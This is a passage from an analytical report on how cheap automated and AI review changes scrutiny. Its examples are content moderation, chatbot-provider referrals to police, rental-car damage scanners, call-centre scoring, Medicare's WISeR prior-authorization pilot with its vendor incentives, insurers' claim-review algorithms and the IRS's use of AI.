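Meta said it made the change to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence others needed before removing a post, and in some cases required several layers of review. It continued to proactively hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change less than two weeks before President Trump's inauguration, and many critics suspected that politics mattered more than error rates.

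Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, down from 730 million in the quarter before, and its removals for hateful conduct were the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta estimated that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States over the same period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%.

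Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test of accuracy than the number of mistakes, because a platform that removes half as much will make about half as many mistakes even if it gets no better at telling good posts from bad. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, and the later figures are around 90%, so accuracy probably improved, though by less than the headline suggests. The comparison is loose because Meta may not have measured the two in the same way.

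It is harder to judge how much violating content got through. Meta found prevalence largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The rise in violent and graphic content is small in absolute terms, but it is more than a third. Meta attributed it partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

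The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger difference in a narrower set of data, nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. ASIS International (2026) reported that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after, and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600. In AFP's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025.

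Both could be right, because an extra 54,000 abusive comments would barely change an average over hundreds of billions of items, and they would still matter a great deal to the few hundred people who received them. But the study can't establish that Meta's decision caused the rise. A new president and Congress took office in the same month, so politicians may have attracted more abuse under any moderation policy.

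Whatever the motive, Meta's decision shows that a reviewer can stop checking every item after building the system to do it. Scanning a post for bullying was no more expensive in February 2025 than in December 2024. Meta complained about wrongful removals and frustrated users, which cheaper scanning does not reduce unless it is also more accurate.

### Private conversations with chatbots

Moderation mostly concerns things people publish. AI companies also screen what people write to chatbots in private. Earlier private writing, such as diaries, had no routine reviewer.

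OpenAI's account of a failure shows how this kind of checking works. In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school, DW reported. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company's automated system had detected the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June. Human reviewers then banned the account but didn't tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. The killer had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

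The scan flagged the account, but people judged that it did not meet the threshold for referral. OpenAI has since loosened that threshold, and its reviewers no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before they refer a case. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police.

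Referrals were still unusual in the summer of 2026, but some had led to prosecutions. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. The report led police to the woman, who had saved many of the calls and messages he had been harassing her with. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

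A case that rests only on what someone typed is harder to assess. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, described a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two referrals by Anthropic in six weeks: this case and another concerning a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa complained that Anthropic had published no threshold for either referral.

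OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). With hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million users in three months, even though the screening covers everyone. Outsiders can't judge from this number alone whether the company is too cautious or too eager. They would also need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those were read by a person, and in how many referrals the police found nothing. OpenAI plans to start publishing reports in early 2027.

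The company chooses to make these referrals, which are separate from government requests. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process for government requests, or a good-faith belief that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

Meta and OpenAI moved their thresholds in opposite directions. Meta began to act on fewer flags after complaints about posts it had wrongly removed, while OpenAI began to refer more people to the police after it missed a killer. Once software already reads everything, a company can change how many people it acts against without spending more on scanning, and it is likely to adjust to avoid whichever error embarrassed it most recently. Needless police visits will rarely make the news, so the pressure on AI companies will probably be toward more referrals.

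### Scuffs, roofs and phone calls

Small commercial disputes are the closest real equivalent of the $38 taxi claim. There is less evidence about them, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell or from reporters who followed up a complaint.

Rental companies used to have an employee walk around the returned car, often in a hurry, and small marks went unnoticed or unbilled. In 2025 Hertz began to install scanners made by the Israeli company UVeye, which photograph each car as it drives through and compare the pictures taken before and after the rental. Locations with a scanner should be able to check nearly every car. Hertz said that fewer than 3% of scanned cars had damage it could bill for. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure, and Hertz gave no comparable one for the old inspections, so it can't show how much more damage the scanners find.

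The motoring site The Drive reported that a customer in Atlanta was billed $440 for a one-inch scuff on a wheel, with $250 for the repair and $190 for processing and administration. In the expense example, the cost of following up flags kept the break-even stake well above the cost of reading. If a rental company can charge the customer for the follow-up, it can ignore that cost, and almost any visible mark becomes worth billing. The customer also has to spend time disputing any mistaken charge.

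Home insurers used to inspect a house only when they first sold the policy, if at all, and they renewed many policies for years without looking again. Now they can buy aerial photographs and have software look for worn shingles, overhanging trees or a trampoline. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that one industry program's aircraft photographed areas where 99% of Americans live. The share of roofs that insurers review at each renewal could be much lower.

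The likely errors differ from those of the car scanner. An insurer using an old photograph may drop a customer who has since replaced the roof, and a stain can look like damage from above. The stakes are also far higher than with a scuffed wheel, because homeowners could lose their cover altogether. Inspecting a house is expensive, so cheap imagery brings more homes under review. Consumer advocates reported a surge in complaints from homeowners who had lost their insurance over an aerial image, but complaints can't show what share of the decisions were wrong.

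Call center supervisors traditionally listened to a handful of each agent's calls a month. Vendors of scoring software usually say that this covered 1% to 3% of calls and that their software covers 100%. Both figures are the vendors' own, but the large difference in cost makes them plausible. A ten-minute call is about 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4-mini could read and score for about a third of a cent, not counting transcription. Having a supervisor paid $30 an hour listen to the same call costs $5.

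Checking every call reveals more about a worker than checking a small sample. An agent who skips a required disclosure on 10% of calls has a 59% chance of a clean record if a supervisor hears only five of them. Software that scores all 400 of the agent's calls in a month would find about 40 failures. But if it wrongly fails 5% of the good calls, it also adds about 18 false marks a month. An agent who never skips the disclosure would get about 20. When supervisors sampled calls, that agent might have gone years without an unfair mark, and any unfair mark would have come from someone who had listened to the call.

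## Prior approval and denial in health insurance

A health insurer can step in before a treatment happens, whereas a rental company bills for a scuffed wheel after the customer has returned the car. Under *prior authorization*, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. American insurers relied on this kind of control for decades before they had software that could read a medical record.

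The doctor's office checks whether the treatment needs approval, fills in a form about the patient's condition and earlier treatments, and sends it to the insurer with the medical notes, for many years mostly by fax. Someone at the insurer compares the request with its written criteria and replies, typically in one to five working days. If the insurer says no, the doctor can try again with better documents, appeal, choose another treatment or give up. The patient can also pay the full price.

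### How having to ask reduces use

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients who would each get a back injection if no approval were needed. The insurer starts to require approval, and each request takes the staff half an hour. The doctor expects little benefit for ten of the patients and doesn't submit requests for them. The insurer refuses five of the other 90 requests, so 85 patients get the injection. Use has fallen by 15%, but the insurer's denial rate is only 5.6%, because the doctor never requested ten of the 15 missing injections.

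If g is the share of cases in which the doctor doesn't ask, and r is the share of requests that the insurer refuses for good, use falls by

1 − (1 − g) × (1 − r).

A published denial rate says something about r and nothing about g.

Economists call such a hurdle an *ordeal*. The argument for it is that a doctor who believes in a treatment will put up with the paperwork, so the hurdle removes the cases that matter least. The insurer also learns things from the form that it can't otherwise know, such as which drugs the patient has already tried. But a doctor's willingness to fill in forms surely also depends on how many staff the office has, which has nothing to do with the patient's need.

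The best measurement comes from prescription drugs. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Its drug program randomly assigns many low-income members to private plans, which differ in which drugs need approval. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) uses this random assignment to compare people in the same region and year whose plans did and did not require approval for the same drug. These members pay almost nothing for covered medicine, so differences in what patients pay can't explain the results.

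A prior authorization requirement reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took neither. The restricted drugs were much more expensive than the alternatives, so spending on substitutes offset only 13.5% of the savings. Use fell less for drugs in high-benefit classes, which suggests that the requirement screened out some less beneficial use. But use also fell slightly more among older and non-white patients, which is harder to justify.

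Brot and colleagues then simulated a ban on prior authorization. Drug spending would have risen by $96 per member per year, or 3.6%, while paperwork costs would have fallen by about $10. They had no data on the time that doctors and insurers spent, so they based the $10 estimate on earlier studies of the cost per request.

It is much less clear whether patients lost more than the program saved. Brot and colleagues estimate that the forgone drugs were worth about $56 a year to patients if prior authorization screened out only the people who valued them least, and about $207 if it screened people out at random. The program's net saving of $86 exceeds the first figure by $30 and falls short of the second by $121. The estimates of prior authorization's effect on health were too imprecise to rule out either large harm or a large benefit.

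Until recently, the public could not see how often most health insurers denied requests for prior approval. A federal rule now requires many insurers to publish their denial rates. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reported an analysis of these data by KFF, a health policy research group, which found that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. Rates among major insurers ranged from 2% to 25%.

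| Market | Insurer with the highest denial rate | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans that replace traditional Medicare) | UnitedHealth | 17% |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | Independence Health Group | 23% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplaces | Centene | 25% |

Insurers' denial rates are hard to compare. An insurer that requires approval for routine scans will approve nearly all of them and report a low denial rate, even though it puts far more people through the process than an insurer that requires approval only for a few doubtful operations. A low rate can also mean that doctors have stopped submitting requests they expect to be denied.

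### Traditional Medicare starts to ask

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, almost never required prior approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), traditional Medicare's prior authorization programs reviewed 3.1 million of 1.2 billion claims in fiscal 2023, or about one in 390. Private Medicare Advantage plans made 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member in 2023, compared with 0.01 in traditional Medicare.

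In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It chose one technology company per state to review requests for prior approval and encouraged the companies to use AI. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* lists the services covered in 2026. The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain. The others include implanted nerve stimulators, bone cement for fractured vertebrae, fusion of the neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, devices for incontinence, treatment for impotence and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS considers these services vulnerable to fraud and waste, and judged that patients could safely wait for a decision.

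KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that about 207,500 people in the six states received one of the listed services in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on these services, mostly because their average price rose from $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. CMS separately cut that price nationwide on the day WISeR began, and expected spending on skin substitutes to fall by nearly 90%. The cut therefore removed most of the money at stake in WISeR before the vendors reviewed any requests.

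A doctor in these states can send a request to the vendor directly or through the contractor that normally pays Medicare claims. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that it checks the doctor's credentials and Medicare enrollment and whether the procedure is eligible, then compares the medical notes with Medicare's coverage criteria. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or within two if delay would endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

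The doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval. The contractor then holds the bill while the vendor asks for the medical records, and refuses payment if they don't arrive within 45 days. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that only a small number of claims used to go through such a check before payment. It concludes that doctors' participation in WISeR is largely involuntary, since they can only choose between a check before treatment and one after it.

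Software can approve a request by itself, but CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician working for the vendor to conduct a medical review before any refusal. The doctor who made the request can resubmit it as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. If the vendor still refuses, the doctor can provide the treatment anyway, wait for the contractor to reject the bill, and appeal.

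CMS also lets doctors earn an exemption if they submit at least ten requests and at least 90% are approved. The first exemptions are due to start in July 2026. Each lasts at least a year, during which the vendor may ask for records no more than ten times. Under the break-even rule, fully reviewing these doctors' work would mostly waste money, because their share of bad claims is low.

### Paying the vendor for refusals

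CMS pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. It pays the WISeR vendors only when they refuse something. For each refusal that stands, the vendor receives

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous year for a visit that included the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that the regular contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the vendor earns nothing for savings that predate it. The quality multiplier, based on a score for matters such as accuracy and speed, is 100% for a score of at least 85, 95% for a score from 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower.

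Medicare paid a national average of $17,200 for a visit involving a nerve stimulator in 2024, according to KFF. The 5% discount and the $500 Medicare cost of an injection visit in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Refused service | Benchmark | Payment with a high quality score | Payment with the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injection | $500 | $119 | $107 |
| Nerve stimulator | $17,200 | $4,085 | $3,677 |

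The vendor loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this discourages wrongful refusals. It says vendors have another reason to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service.

Those measures do deter wrongful refusals, but only if the doctor persists. If the doctor gives up, the vendor keeps its payment whether or not the patient needed the treatment. The vendor may also refuse a request for insufficient documentation, and it can be paid for that refusal too. If a clinician's review costs the vendor $40, and the cost of resubmissions is left aside, refusing an injection would be profitable unless the chance of a reversal was above about 66%. For a stimulator, the threshold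 would be about 99%.

The quality multiplier does little to deter wrongful refusals. A vendor that fell from the top quality band to the bottom would lose 10% of its income, which it could make up with 11% more refusals. CMS also audits decisions and can, at its discretion, impose stronger sanctions by withholding payments, demanding a corrective plan or expelling the vendor. Whether these sanctions offset the payment formula's incentive to refuse depends on how many wrongful refusals the audits find and how often CMS acts on them.

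Under the formula, the vendor also earns nothing when doctors never request a treatment. In the clinic example, Medicare would keep the whole saving from the ten patients whose doctor didn't ask, and share only the saving from the five refusals. A vendor that wanted to maximize its income would prefer doctors to send weak requests that it could refuse, so it has no financial reason to make a first request unpleasant, though it does have one to discourage doctors from asking again after a refusal.

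GAO concluded in May 2026 that WISeR effectively moved decisions from the contractors to the vendors. It found that this change, together with the new technology and pay, could affect which claims Medicare covers, so CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not find that vendors had refused care improperly, and it considered the eventual effect on coverage decisions unclear.

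### What happened to the targeted services

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, which holds electronic health records from more than 300 million patients. They compared monthly use of the targeted services among traditional Medicare patients in the six states with use in the rest of the country, over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. If use would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, the gap that opened after January is the program's effect.

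Steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the remaining targeted services fell by about 20%. The effect was larger at first.

| Fall relative to other states | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | about 21% | about 9% |
| Other targeted services | 21% | 18% |

In the paper's unadjusted counts, cited by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Most of the measured effect on injections therefore comes from growth outside the pilot states, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that injections would have grown similarly in the pilot states without the program.

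Neprash and Barnett tested that assumption with services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out. If something other than prior authorization were reducing use in the six states, use of these services should have fallen too. The researchers found no significant change. This is good evidence, but the services are rare enough that even a moderate difference could fail to reach significance. KFF named two that CMS had delayed, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, which together made up less than 1% of spending on the original list. In the unadjusted counts, use of the omitted services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a relative fall of about 7%. The falls in the targeted services were still two to three times as large.

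The effect on injections may have faded for several reasons. Neprash and Barnett suggested that the new process had early problems, that doctors learned to meet the requirements, or both. Delay alone could also explain the pattern. An injection that waited six weeks for approval could move from the first quarter to the second, making the program's effect look too large in the first and too small in the second. CMS also changed the documents it requires for injections after March, as ACR's *Peripheral Nerve Coverage Policies* records, which may have made approval easier. Data for later quarters should help to separate these explanations.

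The study can't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, which Neprash called the key question. Barnett, also a practicing physician, worried that doctors were adapting so quickly that the extra work might change relatively little about who gets care.

The savings are probably modest too. Medicare spent about $2 billion nationally on the listed services in 2024, excluding skin substitutes. The six states had about a fifth of the patients, so they probably accounted for roughly $400 million. Cutting that by 15% to 20% would save $60 million to $80 million a year, before subtracting the vendors' share and the cost of extra work in doctors' offices.

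### Delays, refusals and warnings

Much of what the public knows about how the vendors behaved comes from records about WISeR that EFF sued CMS for in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages of them that September. Many answers took longer than the promised three days, and one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

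A refusal rate above 50% can't fairly be compared with KFF's figures for private insurers, which are all far lower. Doctors in Washington were using a new system with new forms, and some refusals may have been for missing documents that the doctor then supplied. Use of the targeted services across the six states fell by about a fifth at most, so either Virtix was unusual or many patients got their treatment anyway.

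CMS itself was unhappy with several vendors. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that later records from the same lawsuit include letters the agency sent to four of the six vendors between January and March.

| Vendor and state | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
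| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and a questionable pattern of denials | None in the records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working at an extended deadline | None in the records |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. EFF and a member of Congress say the agency also ordered Virtix to submit one, but Virtix told Healthcare Dive it had received no such order.

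Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for approval. In Washington, a survey of 16 hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The people giving these accounts had reason to complain, and the survey appeared in a Democratic senator's report, so this evidence can't show how common serious harm was. The letters don't show that any patient lost necessary care. Still, CMS's own complaints about missing letters and a broken portal make the doctors' accounts of delay easy to believe.

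CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* defends the program as enforcing existing coverage rules for a narrow set of services that can cause pain, bleeding or infection in patients who don't need them. It points to past prosecutions of providers who billed Medicare for expensive treatments from which patients may not have benefited. It also cites clinicians' review of every refusal, the agency's audits and patients' unchanged right to appeal. These points can all be true even if the rollout goes badly, and the complaints so far concern the rollout more than the choice of services.

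Congress has not settled whether to continue WISeR. In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on funding for the program, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Congress's stopgap spending law, which expires on December 11, 2026, left the program running.

### Cigna and UnitedHealth

WISeR followed several years of argument about private insurers' algorithms. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the test or procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and marked mismatches for refusal. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

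The system's history fits the break-even rule closely. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for refusing a claim, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse them. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, did not use AI, and covered only inexpensive tests and procedures. It also said PxDx denied nobody care because the patients had already received it, though they could still be left with the bill.

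Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. No court had yet decided whether the refusals were wrong.

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns larger sums. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. Families of patients in Medicare Advantage plans sued UnitedHealth that November. The company said the tool guided staff but did not make coverage decisions.

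The plaintiffs claimed that the tool was wrong 90% of the time, because patients who appealed a refusal usually won. But very few patients appealed, and those with strong cases were presumably more likely to do so, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of the other refusals were wrong. A Senate subcommittee offered better evidence in 2024, when it found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its review. The rise can't be attributed to the software alone, though, because many insurers had relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic.

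In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that the company had broken its contracts with them. UnitedHealth had until April 29, 2026 to hand over tens of thousands of documents about its nH Predict tool, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. Those documents may show how often staff overruled the tool.

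Both disputes are about how much the human reviewers really decided. CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal, and several states have since adopted similar rules. Cigna's doctors also signed every refusal, so these rules protect patients only if the clinician has the time and freedom to disagree with the software.

### What the software added

WISeR introduced a new requirement, new reviewers, a new way of paying them and new technology in the same month. The comparison states got none of these, so Neprash and Barnett measured the effect of the whole package. There are good reasons to think the requirement caused most of that effect.

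Prior authorization reduced use of restricted drugs by 26.9% in a study covering 2007 to 2015, when doctors mostly faxed their forms and people read them. Drugs and back injections are different, but a fall of 15% to 20% is well within what faxed forms and human reviewers can achieve.

Ohio offers a more direct clue. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it was ready. Some features were still unfinished or untested in April. If Innovaccer did as it planned, Ohio's doctors had to ask for approval and risked delay, but they faced hardly any refusals and no real AI. A fall in Ohio as large as in the other five states would suggest that having to ask was enough to cause it, while a much smaller fall would suggest that refusals, or the fear of them, mattered more. The headline results combine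 all six states, but anyone with the data could compare Ohio with the other five.

The obstacle to prior authorization in traditional Medicare was partly legal, as it was with the customs exemption for small parcels. CMS had to waive legal limits on prior authorization, using its power to test new payment models. The cost of review wasn't what had kept it out, since private plans were already making 1.8 decisions per member a year.

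Cheap reading may have mattered more for the contract. In the earlier example of a clinic with 100 patients, the illustrative figures were $500 for an injection and $40 for a clinician's review. If clinicians read all 90 requests, the reviews cost $3,600. The five refusals save Medicare only $2,500, but the ten injections that the doctor never requested save another $5,000. The requirement therefore saves more than it costs even without software, as long as the savings from deterrence are counted.

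A WISeR vendor receives nothing for the ten and about $594 for the five refusals, which is far too little to pay clinicians to read every request. If software instead reads the requests at about 12 cents each, the price of reading a long claim file with GPT-5.5, and a clinician looks only at the ten it flags, the vendor spends about $410 and makes a profit. On these figures, Medicare could have saved money with human reviewers, but no one would have done the work for a quarter of the value of what they refused.

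Software could also weaken the effect. CMS wants vendors to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and doctors are starting to use AI to prepare their requests. If a request took a few seconds, the doctor in the example might make one for all 100 patients, and use would then depend almost entirely on how strict the vendor was. That could be an improvement, because care would depend on the patient's condition rather than on the doctor's willingness to make a request. The accuracy of refusals would also matter much more than it does now.

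Automation's greater long-run effect may be to increase the number of treatments that need approval. Brot and colleagues found that extending prior authorization to every unrestricted drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved, and that insurers had mostly confined it to expensive drugs with few users. Software lowers the insurer's share of the paperwork cost, but the doctor's share stays largely the same unless doctors automate too. An insurer that ignores other people's compliance costs would require approval even where doing so costs more overall than it saves.

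A planning document from June 2025, among the records that EFF obtained, listed services that CMS might add to WISeR in later years, including MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances. A three-day review would be too slow for an air ambulance, so adding that service would require software that returns a decision almost at once.

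## Tax audits and the limits of follow-up

A health insurer saves money as soon as it refuses a request. A tax authority that finds a mistake on a return has to prove it, bill the taxpayer and collect the money, and people still do much of that work. The IRS is a test of whether machine review can widen scrutiny without them, because in mid-2025 it had more AI projects than ever, and it lost about a quarter of its staff that year.

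### From a return to a payment

The automatic matching that makes wages hard to hide also covers what banks and brokers report to the IRS. If a return doesn't match those reports, the IRS can send a notice proposing a corrected bill. A related program uses the same reports to prepare a return for someone who never filed. The IRS spends very little staff time on a taxpayer who accepts or ignores the notice.

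Matching works only for income that somebody else reports. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of income when an employer both reports it and withholds tax, and about 55% of income that others rarely report, such as a builder's cash takings. To find hidden cash or inflated expenses, the IRS scores each return by how likely an audit is to change it. Its standard formula is based on past audits of a representative sample of taxpayers. Staff or software then choose which items to question, and the case waits until an auditor is available.

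The IRS conducts most audits by letter, asking for proof of one or two items, such as a receipt or a child's school record. In a field audit, an agent goes through the taxpayer's books in person, which can take more than a year for a large company. If the IRS decides that more tax is due, the taxpayer can appeal or go to court before the debt becomes final. The IRS then sends automated notices demanding payment, and if those fail, staff can phone, visit, or take money from wages or bank accounts.

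The IRS's *Compliance presence*, the enforcement chapter of its annual Data Book, gives the results for fiscal 2025, which ended that September.

| Program | Cases closed | Additional tax | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 497,621 | $26.8 billion | about $53,900 |
| Automated matching | 987,460 | $5.9 billion | about $6,000 |
| Returns constructed for people who didn't file | 592,773 | $2.9 billion | about $4,900 |

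The two matching programs, both much older than modern AI, closed three times as many cases as the auditors did. Audits still accounted for three-quarters of the additional tax. (These are the amounts the IRS proposed or assessed, and it will collect less.)

Few taxpayers ever meet an auditor. The rates below are for tax year 2021, the latest for which the normal time limit on audits has passed. They come from the Data Book and from Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?*

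| Type of return | Share audited |
|---|---|
| All individual returns | 0.3% |
| Individuals with income of $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
| Individuals with income of $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| Individuals with income of $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| Estates | 2.6% |
| Most other types | 0.1% to 0.4% |

The audit rate does not rise steadily with income. Brotman Law's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026* (2026), a tax firm's summary of recent IRS Data Books, gives a rate of about 0.4% for people who reported between $1 and $25,000, slightly above the overall average. The overall rate was about 1.1% in 2010, so audits became much rarer over a decade while software improved a great deal.

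### What the IRS uses AI for

In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI uses, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many don't involve checking anyone, such as voice bots that answer taxpayers' questions and tools that translate 60-year-old computer code. Of the 43 aimed at tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation. Most of these give a return a risk score or recommend an investigation, and an official decides whether to go ahead. Generative AI also drafts document requests and audit reports for agents to review, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses, and Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

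The clearest case of a machine replacing people is in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The report describes a model that reviews every individual return, except those the IRS suspects of identity theft, and picks the three items most worth examining. People used to do this by hand. The IRS moved 14 of them to audit work and estimated that they could generate another $26.1 million in assessments a year, or about $1.9 million each. The gain the IRS estimated therefore depends on having more people to do the follow-up. The 14 are a tiny part of an enforcement staff of about 20,000.

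A second model, which chooses whom to audit, did less well. In a pilot it found more tax per hour of audit work, but more of its audits ended with no change to the tax bill. For example, if each method ran 100 audits of ten hours each, the old one might find $8,000 in each of 70 audits, or $560 an hour, and the new one $12,000 in each of 55, or $660 an hour. The new method would raise more tax, but 45 people instead of 30 would go through an audit that changed nothing. The IRS commissioner had told Congress that AI could reduce fruitless audits. The agency had not decided whether to deploy the model.

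The IRS also built a model to find risky returns from large partnerships, businesses whose profits pass through to the partners' own tax returns. Some have thousands of partners and several tiers of other partnerships above them. The agency had planned to raise its audit rate for large, complex partnerships from 0.1% to 1%. By April 2024 it had selected 82 returns that the model rated as high risk, and none of those audits had closed when TIGTA reported. TIGTA also found that the IRS had tested its models before using them but not afterwards, and had no process for checking whether any of them did better than the methods they replaced.

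The IRS seems to have enough ways to choose cases. According to a document described by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, it already used more than 100 systems and 700 methods to identify the most valuable ones. The newspaper also reported that the IRS had paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million to test three more models.

### Fewer auditors, fewer audits

TIGTA's August 2026 enforcement report compares the years before and after the staff cuts. The figures here come from a detailed account of the report on the tax news site Taxgirl, *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

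| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting unpaid bills | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| New audits of individuals with income over $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| New audits of partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

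Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue from collection hardly changed. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, collection grew by 17% over the two years largely because the IRS resumed automated notices that it had paused during the pandemic. Software can do most of the work of sending these notices because the IRS has already established what the taxpayer owes, whereas an audit requires an investigation to establish it.

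The number of new audits is better evidence about the staff cuts than the fall in audit revenue, because audits can take years and much of the money that arrived in 2025 came from cases that began earlier. The division that handles small businesses told TIGTA that it had paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because it didn't know what resources it would have. Counts of the decline differ. TIGTA's figures for individuals add up to about 387,000 new audits in 2024 and 307,000 in 2025, a fall of 21%, though Taxgirl also gives a fall of 30%. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* cites the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an internal watchdog, which counted over 120,000 fewer.

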